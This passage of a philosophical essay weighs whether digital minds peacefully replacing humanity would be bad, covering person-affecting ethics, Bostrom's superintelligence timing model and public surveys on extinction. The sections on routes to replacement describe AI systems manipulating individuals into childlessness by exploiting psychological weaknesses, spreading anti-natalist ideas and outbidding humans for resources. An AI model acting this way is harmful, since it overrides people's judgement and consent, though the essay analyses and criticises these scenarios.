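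Frick defends neutrality against Broome, and his account of moral reasons suggests an answer. On that account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on those people existing. Similarly, you can satisfy the requirement to keep your promises by keeping one you make or by making none, and you violate it only by breaking one. Likewise, creating a miserable person violates a requirement that not creating her would have satisfied, while creating a happy person satisfies it no better than creating nobody.

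On this account, the harm to the living is a reason not to choose HARMFUL over EMPTY, and the happiness of the minds is no reason to choose it. We therefore don't have to weigh the harm against something incomparable, and HARMFUL is the wrong choice. The account applies neutrality to reasons for acting instead of to the value of whole outcomes.

This view also makes our reasons depend on which other options we have. If EMPTY were impossible and the minds were certain to exist, their well-being would count in full and we would have reason to prefer HARMFUL to MILD. When EMPTY is available, HARMFUL is wrong and MILD is permissible. This is odd, but less odd than a theory on which creating happy strangers can offset the ruin of everyone alive even though it does not count as a benefit.

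Frick, like Broome, supports neutrality by pointing out that we ignore the descendants of people saved by safer roads. Beard and Kaczmarek object that we ignore the descendants who will have bad lives as well as those who will have good ones, whereas neutrality covers only the good lives. They suspect that we leave descendants out because we know so little about them. When a project such as genetic screening aims to improve the lives of future people, we do count those people. The point about bad lives is persuasive, but Frick can accept the point about genetic screening, because a reason conditional on someone's existence is still a reason to improve the lives of people who will exist.

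### Thornley's dilemma

Many philosophers have found ways to respond to the non-identity problem. Heyd, Boonin, Roberts and Spencer accept that we may create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, while wide views such as Meacham's and Frick's avoid that conclusion. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* therefore offers a new case against each group. It argues against any view on which, other things being equal, we may create happy people but needn't.

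The case against narrow views is called Expanded Non-Identity:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | never exists |
| Option 2 | never exists | 100 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 |

If only the first two options are available, narrow views permit both. Once Option 3 is available as well, a narrow view must say at least one of the following:

- **Option 1 is still permissible.** We may then give Amy a life at 1 when we could have given her 10, and given Bobby a good life too, with perfect equality between them.
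- **Option 3 is permissible.** We may then lower Bobby from 100 to 10 merely in order to create Amy with a mediocre life.
- **Only Option 2 is permissible.** Adding Option 3, which is itself wrong, has then made Option 1 wrong.

Thornley retells a joke to show how strange the last answer is. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waiter comes back to say there is also cherry, and Morgenbesser replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry.

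The last answer is still the best one for a narrow view, and it is less silly than the joke makes it look. Cherry pie has no bearing on whether apple pie is good. But with Option 3 available, Amy could have had 10, so she has a complaint about Option 1 that she didn't have before. Bobby would have a larger complaint about Option 3, and nobody has a complaint about Option 2. If the best choice is the one with the fewest losses, we should expect new options to create new complaints.

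One commenter objected that Amy and Bobby are only names for people who don't yet exist, so we can't treat their identities as settled. Thornley replied that the same problem arises if we describe the options as combining one pair of gametes, another pair, or both.

The case against wide views is Two-Shot Non-Identity. It has two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at 1, and pulling the right one prevents the creation of Bobby at 100. If a rope ties the levers together, we can only pull both, which gives us Amy alone, or neither, which gives us Bobby alone. Wide views say that pulling both is wrong. Now suppose someone cuts the rope, so that we decide about the left lever first and the right lever later. A wide view has three possible replies:

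- **Pulling both levers is now permissible.** The rope then makes a moral difference, although the effects on Amy and Bobby are the same with or without it.
- **Pulling the left lever is wrong.** It is then wrong to create Amy, even though her life would be good and we could still create Bobby. Prospective parents would have to wait until they could give a child the best life they would ever be able to give.
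- **Pulling the right lever is wrong only if we have already pulled the left one.** People who have had one child would then sometimes have to have a second, happier child. A friend who asked whether to have a baby would have to tell you about the children she had or declined to have decades ago.

This case fits replacement well when there are only enough resources for either later humans or digital minds, because CONTINUE and REPLACE are then like the levers tied together. But suppose people have already had children with welfare of 80, and only later learn how to create minds with welfare of 90 without taking anything from those children. If past choices matter in the way the third reply says, they might have to create the minds, though they could have left the world empty if they had stayed childless. If it matters whether the options are tied together, they may decline, even though a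 single choice between the same children and the same minds would have favored the minds.

A defender of wide views might say that the rope matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Creating only Amy seems wrong when one of the two is certain to exist, but less clearly wrong when we could also create both or neither. This reply is reasonable for anyone who already thinks that what we may do depends on the other options, but it doesn't show that the original requirement to prefer Bobby was a requirement to benefit him.

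Lukas Gloor, commenting on EJT's post, questions why a person-affecting view should say what is best for possible people at all. In his version, we care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and we follow a minimal rule towards people we might create, "don't be a jerk". He compares this to a utilitarian parent who cares mainly about humanity at large but won't neglect her own children. The rule would probably forbid building minds at welfare level 10 when we could just as easily build minds at 90, but it wouldn't require us to build any. Gloor rejects the idea of an objective theory of value, so his approach won't satisfy people who want to know which outcome really is better. It would also leave many harder cases to judgement.

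Digital minds raise a further problem if they can divide. Thornley uses cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of their rivals' problems or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Suppose an existing mind could live one life with a well-being of 90 or split into a hundred minds, each with a well-being of 1. If all hundred count as continuations of her, a person-affecting view may have to add up their well-being, which totals 100, and prefer the split. If they count as new people, a mind that copies itself may have ceased to exist, even though each copy remembers being it.

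### The asymmetry when we don't know how lives will go

The cases so far assume that we know how good each life will be. Teruji Thomas argues that existing versions of the asymmetry handle uncertainty badly, and proposes general principles for extending it to risky choices.

Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their design will give 10 billion minds lives at a welfare level of 90. There is a 1% chance that the design has a flaw that would put every life at −20. If the asymmetry applies to lives as they turn out, the expected 2 billion units of misery count against building the minds, and the expected happiness doesn't count in favor. The engineers should then build nothing, and for similar reasons hardly anyone should have children.

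The asymmetry could apply instead to each individual's prospects. Each mind has an expected well-being of 88.9, so the gamble is good for each of them, and building them is permissible. Roberts's defence of settling a distant planet takes this approach. But each mind would have the same prospects in a project that was certain to produce 9.9 billion happy minds and 100 million miserable ones, as long as nobody could tell in advance which would be which. Some people will think the certainty of victims is decisive. Anyone who defends the asymmetry has to decide whether it is, because every real population involves some risk of misery.

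### The repugnant conclusion

The obvious alternative is the total view, which explains why Depletion is bad and why we should choose the careful engineers. But *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that at least some impersonal solutions lead directly to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any large population with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

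On the total view, the 10 billion successors in REPLACE contribute 900 billion units, and the 10 billion later humans in CONTINUE contribute 800 billion. A trillion successors at 1 unit each would contribute a trillion, so they would be better than either group. Each of the trillion might have a life of dull work with slightly more pleasure than pain, and the total view would still rank them above humans who flourish.

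Thornley explains in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that critical-set views avoid this by subtracting a constant from the score of each life. If the constant is 10, the later humans contribute 700 billion units and the trillion minds contribute minus 9 trillion. But a life at 5 then lowers the total, even though it is good for the person who has it.

These views also depend on what counts as one life, which Thornley argues is a reason to prefer the total view. Suppose a view subtracts 10 from the value of each life, and a digital mind with experiences worth 90 in total stops running and restarts eight times. If it has one life, it contributes 80. If it has nine lives worth 10 each, it contributes nothing, although every moment of its experience is the same.

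Parfit hoped to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a two-part principle. As Beard and Kaczmarek report, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. The trillion minds at 1 have the greater total benefit, but each later human benefits 80 times as much as each mind, so we needn't conclude that the outcome with the minds is better overall. Parfit didn't think the principle could necessarily solve the problem by itself. It gives less support to the human side in REPLACE, where the successors benefit more than later humans both in total and individually.

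### What each side must accept

Nobody can avoid every unwelcome result by choosing the right theory, but the results differ in kind:

| Position | What it must accept |
|---|---|
| Strict person-affecting view | Successors at 10 are no worse than different successors at 90, and creating Sam is not bad unless we add a special rule for misery |
| Neutrality about the value of outcomes | Adding happy people can cancel serious harm to the living |
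| Narrow view about what we may do | The best reply to Thornley lets a wrong option make another option wrong |
| Wide view about what we may do | Permission depends on past choices or on whether we choose in one step or two, or it is wrong to have a child too early |
| Possible people have claims | Most acts frustrate someone's claim, and digital minds have claims as well as humans |
| Total view | Enough lives barely worth living are better than 10 billion excellent ones |

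A defender of the person-affecting premise can make most of her commitments easier to accept by applying the premise only to what we are permitted to do. She can then agree that Depletion makes things worse, that Sam's suffering is bad in itself, and even that EMPTY is worse than CONTINUE, while denying that we must prevent every bad outcome. But this restricted premise gives her no grounds for telling people who mourn the end of humanity that nothing bad has happened.

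A critic who rejects the premise can explain why EMPTY is bad, but she still needs an objection to REPLACE. If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, it can also be better without being better for anyone, and in the standard case the successors live better than later humans would have. The arguments from Depletion, existential benefits and total well-being therefore all count in favour of REPLACE. To prefer CONTINUE, she has to show that the successors would not be as well off as the case supposes, or that the world would lose something valuable with humanity that the successors' happiness does not make up for.

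## Whether a real replacement could be harmless

In the standard case, the living have 80 units each by stipulation, whatever comes after them. A real replacement would come with no such guarantee, because people would stop having children for some reason, and that reason might make their lives worse. If it did, one could object on behalf of the living under most person-affecting views, without settling whether an outcome can be worse when it is worse for no one.

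Birth rates might keep falling on their own. An AI economy might make children unaffordable, AI systems might persuade people not to have them, or humanity might decide to stop having them. A real replacement would probably combine several of these causes, but each would give living people different grounds for complaint.

### Falling birth rates

Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity is probably already below replacement. They put the global threshold nearer 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population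 to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the UN's projected peak. Some countries are already far below replacement, including Singapore, where the rate fell to 0.87 in 2025.

There is little sign of a rebound in fertility. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not climbed back. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that no economic force pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman.

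Even so, low birth rates shrink a population very slowly. The rough figures below start from 8 billion people and assume 30-year generations.

| Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years until fewer than 1,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Asia in 2024) | 90% | about 4,800 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 1,400 |
| 0.87 (Singapore in 2025) | 41% | about 540 |

Even if the whole world had Singapore's birth rate from tomorrow, nobody now alive would belong to the last generation. For humanity to die out this way, every group would also have to keep its birth rate low. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) lists Africa and some poor countries elsewhere as exceptions, with rates still at 4 or more children per woman. Any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of humanity and could eventually reverse the decline.

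Most people who lived through such a decline would lose something, though perhaps not much. At Singapore's fertility rate, 100 people have about 41 children and 17 grandchildren, so each young person has many more old people to support. According to Axios' *Historic first* (2026), the number of people aged 65 and over will probably rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion in 2060. Digital minds could relieve much of that burden, but they could do less for people who wanted children and never had them.

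Someone who didn't want children loses nothing by not having them. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life has made it harder to raise a third child and easier to have none. Singapore's government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, but annual births have already dropped below 30,000. This suggests that lack of money isn't the main obstacle there, although some couples may lack time or a big enough flat.

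People largely consent on this route, because each couple decides for itself how many children to have. Nobody is asked to agree to the combined result, but few people think a couple needs the world's permission to stop at one child. Of all the routes, this one comes closest to the standard case.

A voluntary decline in population might not end peacefully, however. Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that a much smaller humanity could be highly vulnerable to threats that a larger one would survive. If an epidemic killed the last half a million people, their deaths would be bad on a person-affecting view because of the harm to them, even if their ancestors had freely chosen small families.

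### Losing work, and then the means to have children

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their livelihoods and influence without any AI attacking them. Economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these institutions can't run without human labour. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocrats have some reason to educate people and keep them fairly content.

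If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might try to protect their position through politics, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. All of this could happen without anyone intending it, and Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a plausible plan for stopping it.

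Kulveit and colleagues think their more extreme scenario, which they call absolute disempowerment, could end in human extinction. In it, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy looks very rich. Entertainment and AI companions may still be almost free.

Long before anyone starved, many people would probably be unable to afford the food and living space that children need. Suppose a couple wants two children but has none, because they can pay for one room and unlimited virtual worlds but not for a second bedroom. A statistician would record a free choice, since nobody forbade them to have children, but choosing the best of a bad set of options doesn't mean they agreed to have only those options. If each partner's life is worth 70 instead of 80 as a result, the whole loss counts on a narrow view, however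 happy the successors are.

The milder scenario, relative disempowerment, is harder for a person-affecting critic to object to. People remain comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues still call this an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. On a person-affecting view, a loss must be a loss to somebody. A woman who would have had 80 in CONTINUE might have 85 as a comfortable dependant of machines. She could complain that nobody asked her, and she might value having a say more than the extra money. But if she doesn't, and she and her friends are happy to have no children, the lost human potential doesn't count as a further harm on this view, because it isn't a loss to anyone.

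*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans steadily lose power. Voters who saw their wages collapsing might interrupt that progress while their votes still counted, so the economic route is far from certain. But it is the clearest example of a replacement in which nobody kills anyone and billions of living people are worse off.

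### Talking people out of having children

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. This case seems to avoid these harms, because everyone who hears the arguments can live a full life and nobody has to be poor.

Whether a replacement is harmless depends largely on how the AI persuades people. It might publish one essay and answer questions about it. Or it might tailor its appeals to each of 8 billion people, having learned, for example, that a lonely man of 25 responds to flattery and a tired mother to guilt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than today's recommendation algorithms do, perhaps until they can reliably override human judgement.

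They also describe how AI could help an ideology against having children to spread. Ideas have always needed human carriers, so ideas that ruined their carriers tended to disappear with them. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep recruiting other people's children. If AI systems can carry and spread ideas by themselves, that limit no longer applies, and the ideology could outlive everyone who acted on it.

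One rough test of consent is whether the same AI could have persuaded the same people of the opposite. If it could just as easily have talked them into having five children each, their agreement is evidence only of its skill at persuasion. People would struggle to apply this test if they relied on AI to help them judge the arguments. An honest AI could also mislead them, for example by sincerely but wrongly assuring them that their successors would be conscious.

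Manipulation needn't make anyone less happy. A man tricked by an AI into childlessness at 30 may still be content at 80. If well-being is just contentment, he is no worse off, but the AI has still wronged him. The safer version of the no-harm argument requires that nobody deceives the living, so it would fail here even if nobody's well-being fell.

AI might also lower birth rates without arguing for anything. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI partners can offer patience and affection that few humans can match. Someone who prefers such a partner to a human spouse may have found what suits her, or she may be hooked on something a company built to keep her attention. She might not be able to tell which, and it is hard to see how anyone else could be sure.

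### Deciding together to stop

A deliberate decision by all of humanity looks better, because people would at least have a say. Suppose 99% of the world's 8 billion people vote to have no more children, and the other 80 million refuse. If the majority lets them continue having children, at three per woman, their descendants will number 8 billion in about 400 years, and humanity won't have ended. If the majority stops them, the replacement is no longer peaceful. So a vote can produce a peaceful replacement only if it is nearly unanimous.

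The plans that people in AI companies discuss fall far short of this standard. Teslo finds it hard to see at what point most of humanity would consent, even to a handover in which humans survive under AI rule.

Even a unanimous vote of adults would leave out the youngest people, who have the most at stake. Suppose every adult agrees on 1 January 2100 that there should be no more births. A girl born that morning will be one of the last humans, and she will live in the ageing world longer than anyone who voted for it. If the decision is postponed until she is 18 and births continue in the meantime, there will be new babies in 2118 who are too young to agree. Everyone affected will be old enough only once births have stopped for 18 years, and by then the change will already be under way.

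Her consent at 18 could still mean something, since she and others her age could have children and keep humanity going. But schools and maternity wards would have closed, and their children would have almost nobody to play with. The choice would be worth less the longer births had stopped.

Making a decision for children who are too young to consent isn't always wrong. Parents constantly do it, for example when they choose which country a child will grow up in, and we think this is acceptable when they have good reason to expect the decision to turn out well for the child. By the same standard, the adults would need good reason to think that being among the last humans would not be bad for the last children, and the adults' own consent can't establish that.

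Overlap also matters when replacement is slow. If it takes two hundred years, most of the people involved will be born after it begins. Many of them may owe their existence to the plan, so it is hard to argue that starting it made them worse off. But once they are alive, each further step can harm them. A plan that does no harm to the people of 2100 might still seriously harm those living in 2160, and a person-affecting view has to count that harm too.

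### Bostrom's sum for the living

All these routes spare people's lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) shows that even an ethics that puts living people first need not be extremely cautious about a route that might kill them.

Bostrom asks when people who already exist should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his simplest model, they either launch it now or never launch it. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

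(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when *x* is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a risk of 50%, people can expect to live 700 more years on average. At 97% they can expect 42, still slightly better than 40, and at 98% only 28. But hardly anyone would live for 42 more years, because a 97% risk means a 97% chance that all 8 billion people die at once and a 3% chance that they live for many centuries.

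The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The answer also depends on death being the worst possible outcome. One commenter on the paper worried that people could end up in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good, launching would be worth it only if the risk were below about 49%.

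In Bostrom's more careful models, waiting makes AI safer while people continue to die of other causes. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under his formula is to wait about nine years and then launch at a risk of about 32%. He also allows for people who care less about distant years, or who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. These changes usually lengthen the wait, though better lives after the launch can shorten it. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

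The paper deliberately leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds. Counting later humans could change the result. Suppose that, unless AI kills everyone, a trillion more people will live for 80 years each. The total is then 80,320 billion years of life without superintelligence and 91,200 billion with a successful launch. Launching increases the expected total only if the risk is below about 12%.

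Because the model leaves out future people, it also gives no grounds for objecting to a peaceful replacement. If superintelligence gave all 8 billion people 1,400 years of life but made them infertile, and digital minds succeeded them, the model's total would include a gain of 1,360 years per person and no loss.

### What Bostrom's critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and then looks mostly at their well-being, ignoring much of what they want. The model has no place for Häggström's own concern for future generations. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 20% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a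 solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

The point about preferences is strong, and people who hold person-affecting views can accept it. If living people want humanity to continue, its end frustrates that desire, and on many accounts of well-being this makes their lives go worse. The model counts these people but leaves out this part of what matters to them.

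A commenter raised a different problem. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, about 7.8 billion, and give the rest very long lives. Most of us would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because survivors of the second could have children.

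Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the certain deaths would mean treating survivors and victims very unequally. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on ideas about killing and equality that are not part of the life-expectancy calculation.

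The basic version of the model eventually recommends launching, because as the risk falls, the recommended wait shrinks by exactly one year for every year that passes. The same commenter also thought the model might never recommend it, since each year's population could have the same reason to wait a few more years. Bostrom acknowledges a related danger in a footnote, which is that each new cohort may put off the launch again if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades.

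Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is merely adopting a person-affecting perspective a "deniability clause", which lets him disown reckless conclusions that others may act on. Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he told commenters that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complex and plausible ethics, like a caucus in a parliament, and that it is useful to work out what each component implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means that his 97% figure isn't enough to decide what anyone should do.

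In the same discussion, one commenter took falling birth rates as a sign that people care much more about their living families than about distant descendants. People probably do, but a woman who decides not to have a child may still be appalled at the idea that nobody will have children.

### When the living have nothing left to complain about

People who want children and can't afford them have a complaint against an economic replacement. The obvious remedy is to make children affordable, but then these people will have some, and humanity may not die out. A replacement can therefore avoid harming the living in this way only if almost nobody wants children and this isn't the result of manipulation. Low birth rates might bring about such a replacement over many centuries, but none of the faster routes seems likely to.

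Person-affecting ethics can therefore give grounds for condemning most realistic replacements, because of what they would do to people alive at the time. Those people might be poor, or an AI might have deceived or killed them. Their disappointment that no humans will follow them can also count against a replacement. If they are neither disappointed nor mistreated, the absence of later humans is no further reason to object on this view.

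## What surveys show about extinction without death

Critics of the no-harm argument find it obvious that it would be bad for humanity to end, even if nobody suffered, while defenders find it just as obvious that a couple who decline to have a happy child wrong nobody. Philosophers mostly report their own reactions or guess at other people's, but psychologists have now asked the public some of these questions.

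Most people think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 579 people, in two American samples and one Chinese sample, about humans going extinct in the next 100 years. In each sample, between 66% and 70% called this bad, 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% called it good. But most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. They thought a painless extinction would be less bad than a painful one, though still bad on average.

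Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, it would breach our duty to protect future generations, and the people dying would be in pain. A peaceful replacement would not involve that pain, and digital minds could preserve human progress. It is harder to guess whether digital minds would count as future generations.

### Parfit's comparison without the deaths

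Parfit thought that in a war that killed everyone, the last 1% of deaths would matter more than the first 99%, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested that prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

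Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which step was greater in badness, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the step from 80% to everyone as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups read different versions:

| Version | British | American |
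|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version comes closest to the standard case. If everyone becomes sterile, humanity ends when the people now alive have died of other causes. Twice as many British participants found this uniquely bad as found the killing of everyone uniquely bad. Among Americans, the share was 29% for sterility and 19% for killing, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In the two samples combined, 39% found sterility uniquely bad and 22% found killing uniquely bad.

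Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims of a lethal catastrophe that they pay less attention to the lost future. But someone who weighed both consistently could also give different answers for death and sterility. Suppose she counts the end of humanity as a loss of 100 billion units on top of any harm to the living, an early death as a loss of 40 units to each victim, and sterility as a loss of 10. With 8 billion people alive, killing 80% of them is a loss of 256 billion units, and killing the other 20% adds 164 billion, including the 100 billion for the end of humanity. She would say that the step from no catastrophe to 80% is greater than the step from 80% to everyone. With sterility, the first step is a loss of 64 billion and the second a loss of 116 billion, so she would say that the second is greater.

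The percentages therefore don't measure how many people hold a further-loss view. To find extinction uniquely bad by this test, someone has to think that losing humanity outweighs the harm of killing, or sterilising, an extra 60% of the world's population. Many people who think losing humanity would be an enormous loss might not think it outweighs that much harm.

Some respondents who found universal sterility uniquely bad may also have been thinking of people already alive. If a fifth of humanity can still have children, everyone else can look forward to a human future, whereas universal sterility would bring the despair of Scheffler's infertile world. Nobody in the survey scenario chose to be sterile, and no digital minds came afterwards. The answers are therefore about an involuntary version of EMPTY and are only indirect evidence about REPLACE.

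Schubert and colleagues also asked the question about the two steps only of people who had given the expected ranking. In the sterility version, this excluded 17% of the British and 8% of the Americans, some of whom may not have minded a world without children. Counting everyone who read that version, 38% of the British and 26% of the Americans found universal sterility uniquely bad.

### Losing a very good future

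The largest change came when participants read that a surviving humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime, depression or sadness. Among the Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% to 77%.

A narrow person-affecting view can't easily explain these answers. If only harm to people alive at the time counts, killing 80% of them is about four times as bad as killing the remaining 20%, however good the world would have been centuries later. Most participants in this group seem to have cared about something more, but it is hard to say what. They had also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so they might have been thinking of the lost happiness, the lost culture or the end of the species.

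For replacement, it matters a great deal which of these concerns respondents had in mind. Someone who minded only the loss of happiness or culture would have little reason to prefer CONTINUE to REPLACE, but someone who wanted humans to enjoy them would have a strong reason. Asking about a version in which digital minds inherit the wonderful future would help separate these views.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might move towards Parfit's view if they thought harder. In both general-public samples, participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. So were people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. Of the 28 of these who gave the expected ranking in the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. That shows the question detects a real difference in outlook, but they may have chosen the cause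 because they already held this view.

### Whether people are neutral about happy lives

Most people seem not to be neutral about making happy people, although Narveson wrote that "we" are. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2021), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one person to a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. The two scores are almost equally far from 4, so on average participants rejected the asymmetry as well as neutrality.

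Narveson might have suspected that participants were thinking of the world's average happiness. In a follow-up with 369 people, about half started from an empty world. Adding a happy person to it scored 5.64, compared with 4.74 for adding one to a world of 10 billion neutral people. Unlike Narveson, these participants thought a world with one extremely happy person was better than an empty one. Only seven others had said that they didn't know or that the question made no sense to them.

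People reject neutrality less firmly when the question is less vivid. In another study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45, again on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

These questions are about which world is better, not what anyone ought to do. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Dean Spears that comes closer to people's reasons for acting. Spears asked whether a child's future happiness or suffering was relevant to a couple's decision to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought both were relevant, while 15% thought only the suffering was. This fits poorly with Frick's defence of the asymmetry as a claim about reasons, though a consideration can be relevant without creating a duty.

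People give suffering extra weight when they judge a whole population. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of 1,000 people would have to be happy for their world to be better than no world. When the happiness felt like falling in love and the unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76%. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so they repeated the question with mild feelings of exactly equal strength. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

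People are much stricter about creating a world than about judging one. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a finding by Caviola and colleagues that people on average wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. If 1% of the digital minds in REPLACE or the later humans in CONTINUE were miserable, the ratio would be 99 to 1, just short of this standard. However, people may not think of having children as pressing a button to create a world.

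The public doesn't consistently follow the total view either. When Caviola and colleagues offered a choice between two equally happy civilisations, participants on average preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. In other experiments, they even favoured adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers raised the average. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. I wouldn't want a theory of population ethics to accommodate all of these answers, but they make it hard to claim that neutrality is common sense.

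### Polls about AI

Polls from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to separate peaceful from violent replacement. Pollsters mostly ask what AI will do, or who should control it:

- **Extinction.** Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.
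- **Destruction.** According to Android Central, most Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 expected AI to destroy humanity one day.
- **Government by AI.** Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) describes a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions. Among likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41% supported it and 49% opposed it.
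- **Regulation.** Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development.

These results don't measure what people think of peaceful replacement. A successionist who looked forward to extinction and a parent who dreaded it could both call it likely. The word "destroy" suggests an attack, and an AI government wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, since people under it could go on having children.

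In an older web survey, *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked people which of 12 futures they preferred. In one, AIs replace humans but allow them a graceful exit, and in another, AIs simply get rid of them. These options come much closer to the question of extinction without death. But the first 14,866 respondents had chosen to take a survey that accompanied Tegmark's book on AI, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

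Many people might object to creating the successors at all. In the 2023 data used in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 69% of a nationally representative American sample supported a ban on sentient AI. Some may have wanted to protect humans, and others to protect the AIs from suffering. The asymmetry supports the second reason.

Even if a pollster described REPLACE accurately, many respondents might give their opinion of EMPTY instead. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. Many respondents who were told that the successors were happy might therefore still picture machines that feel nothing.

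### Bias and wishful thinking

If most people turned out to oppose even peaceful replacement, a successionist could answer that they were biased. Shiller ends his defence of replacement with this argument. He understands why creatures attached to their own existence hesitate to accept his conclusion, but he thinks such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, subculture, race and species, and that we should try to set them aside.

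Attachment to one's own existence can't be the whole explanation, because peaceful replacement cuts nobody's life short. Loyalty to one's own species also can't explain why many people found the extinction of zebras uniquely bad. Participants probably cared less about each zebra's death, which made the loss of the species stand out, but they evidently thought the loss mattered.

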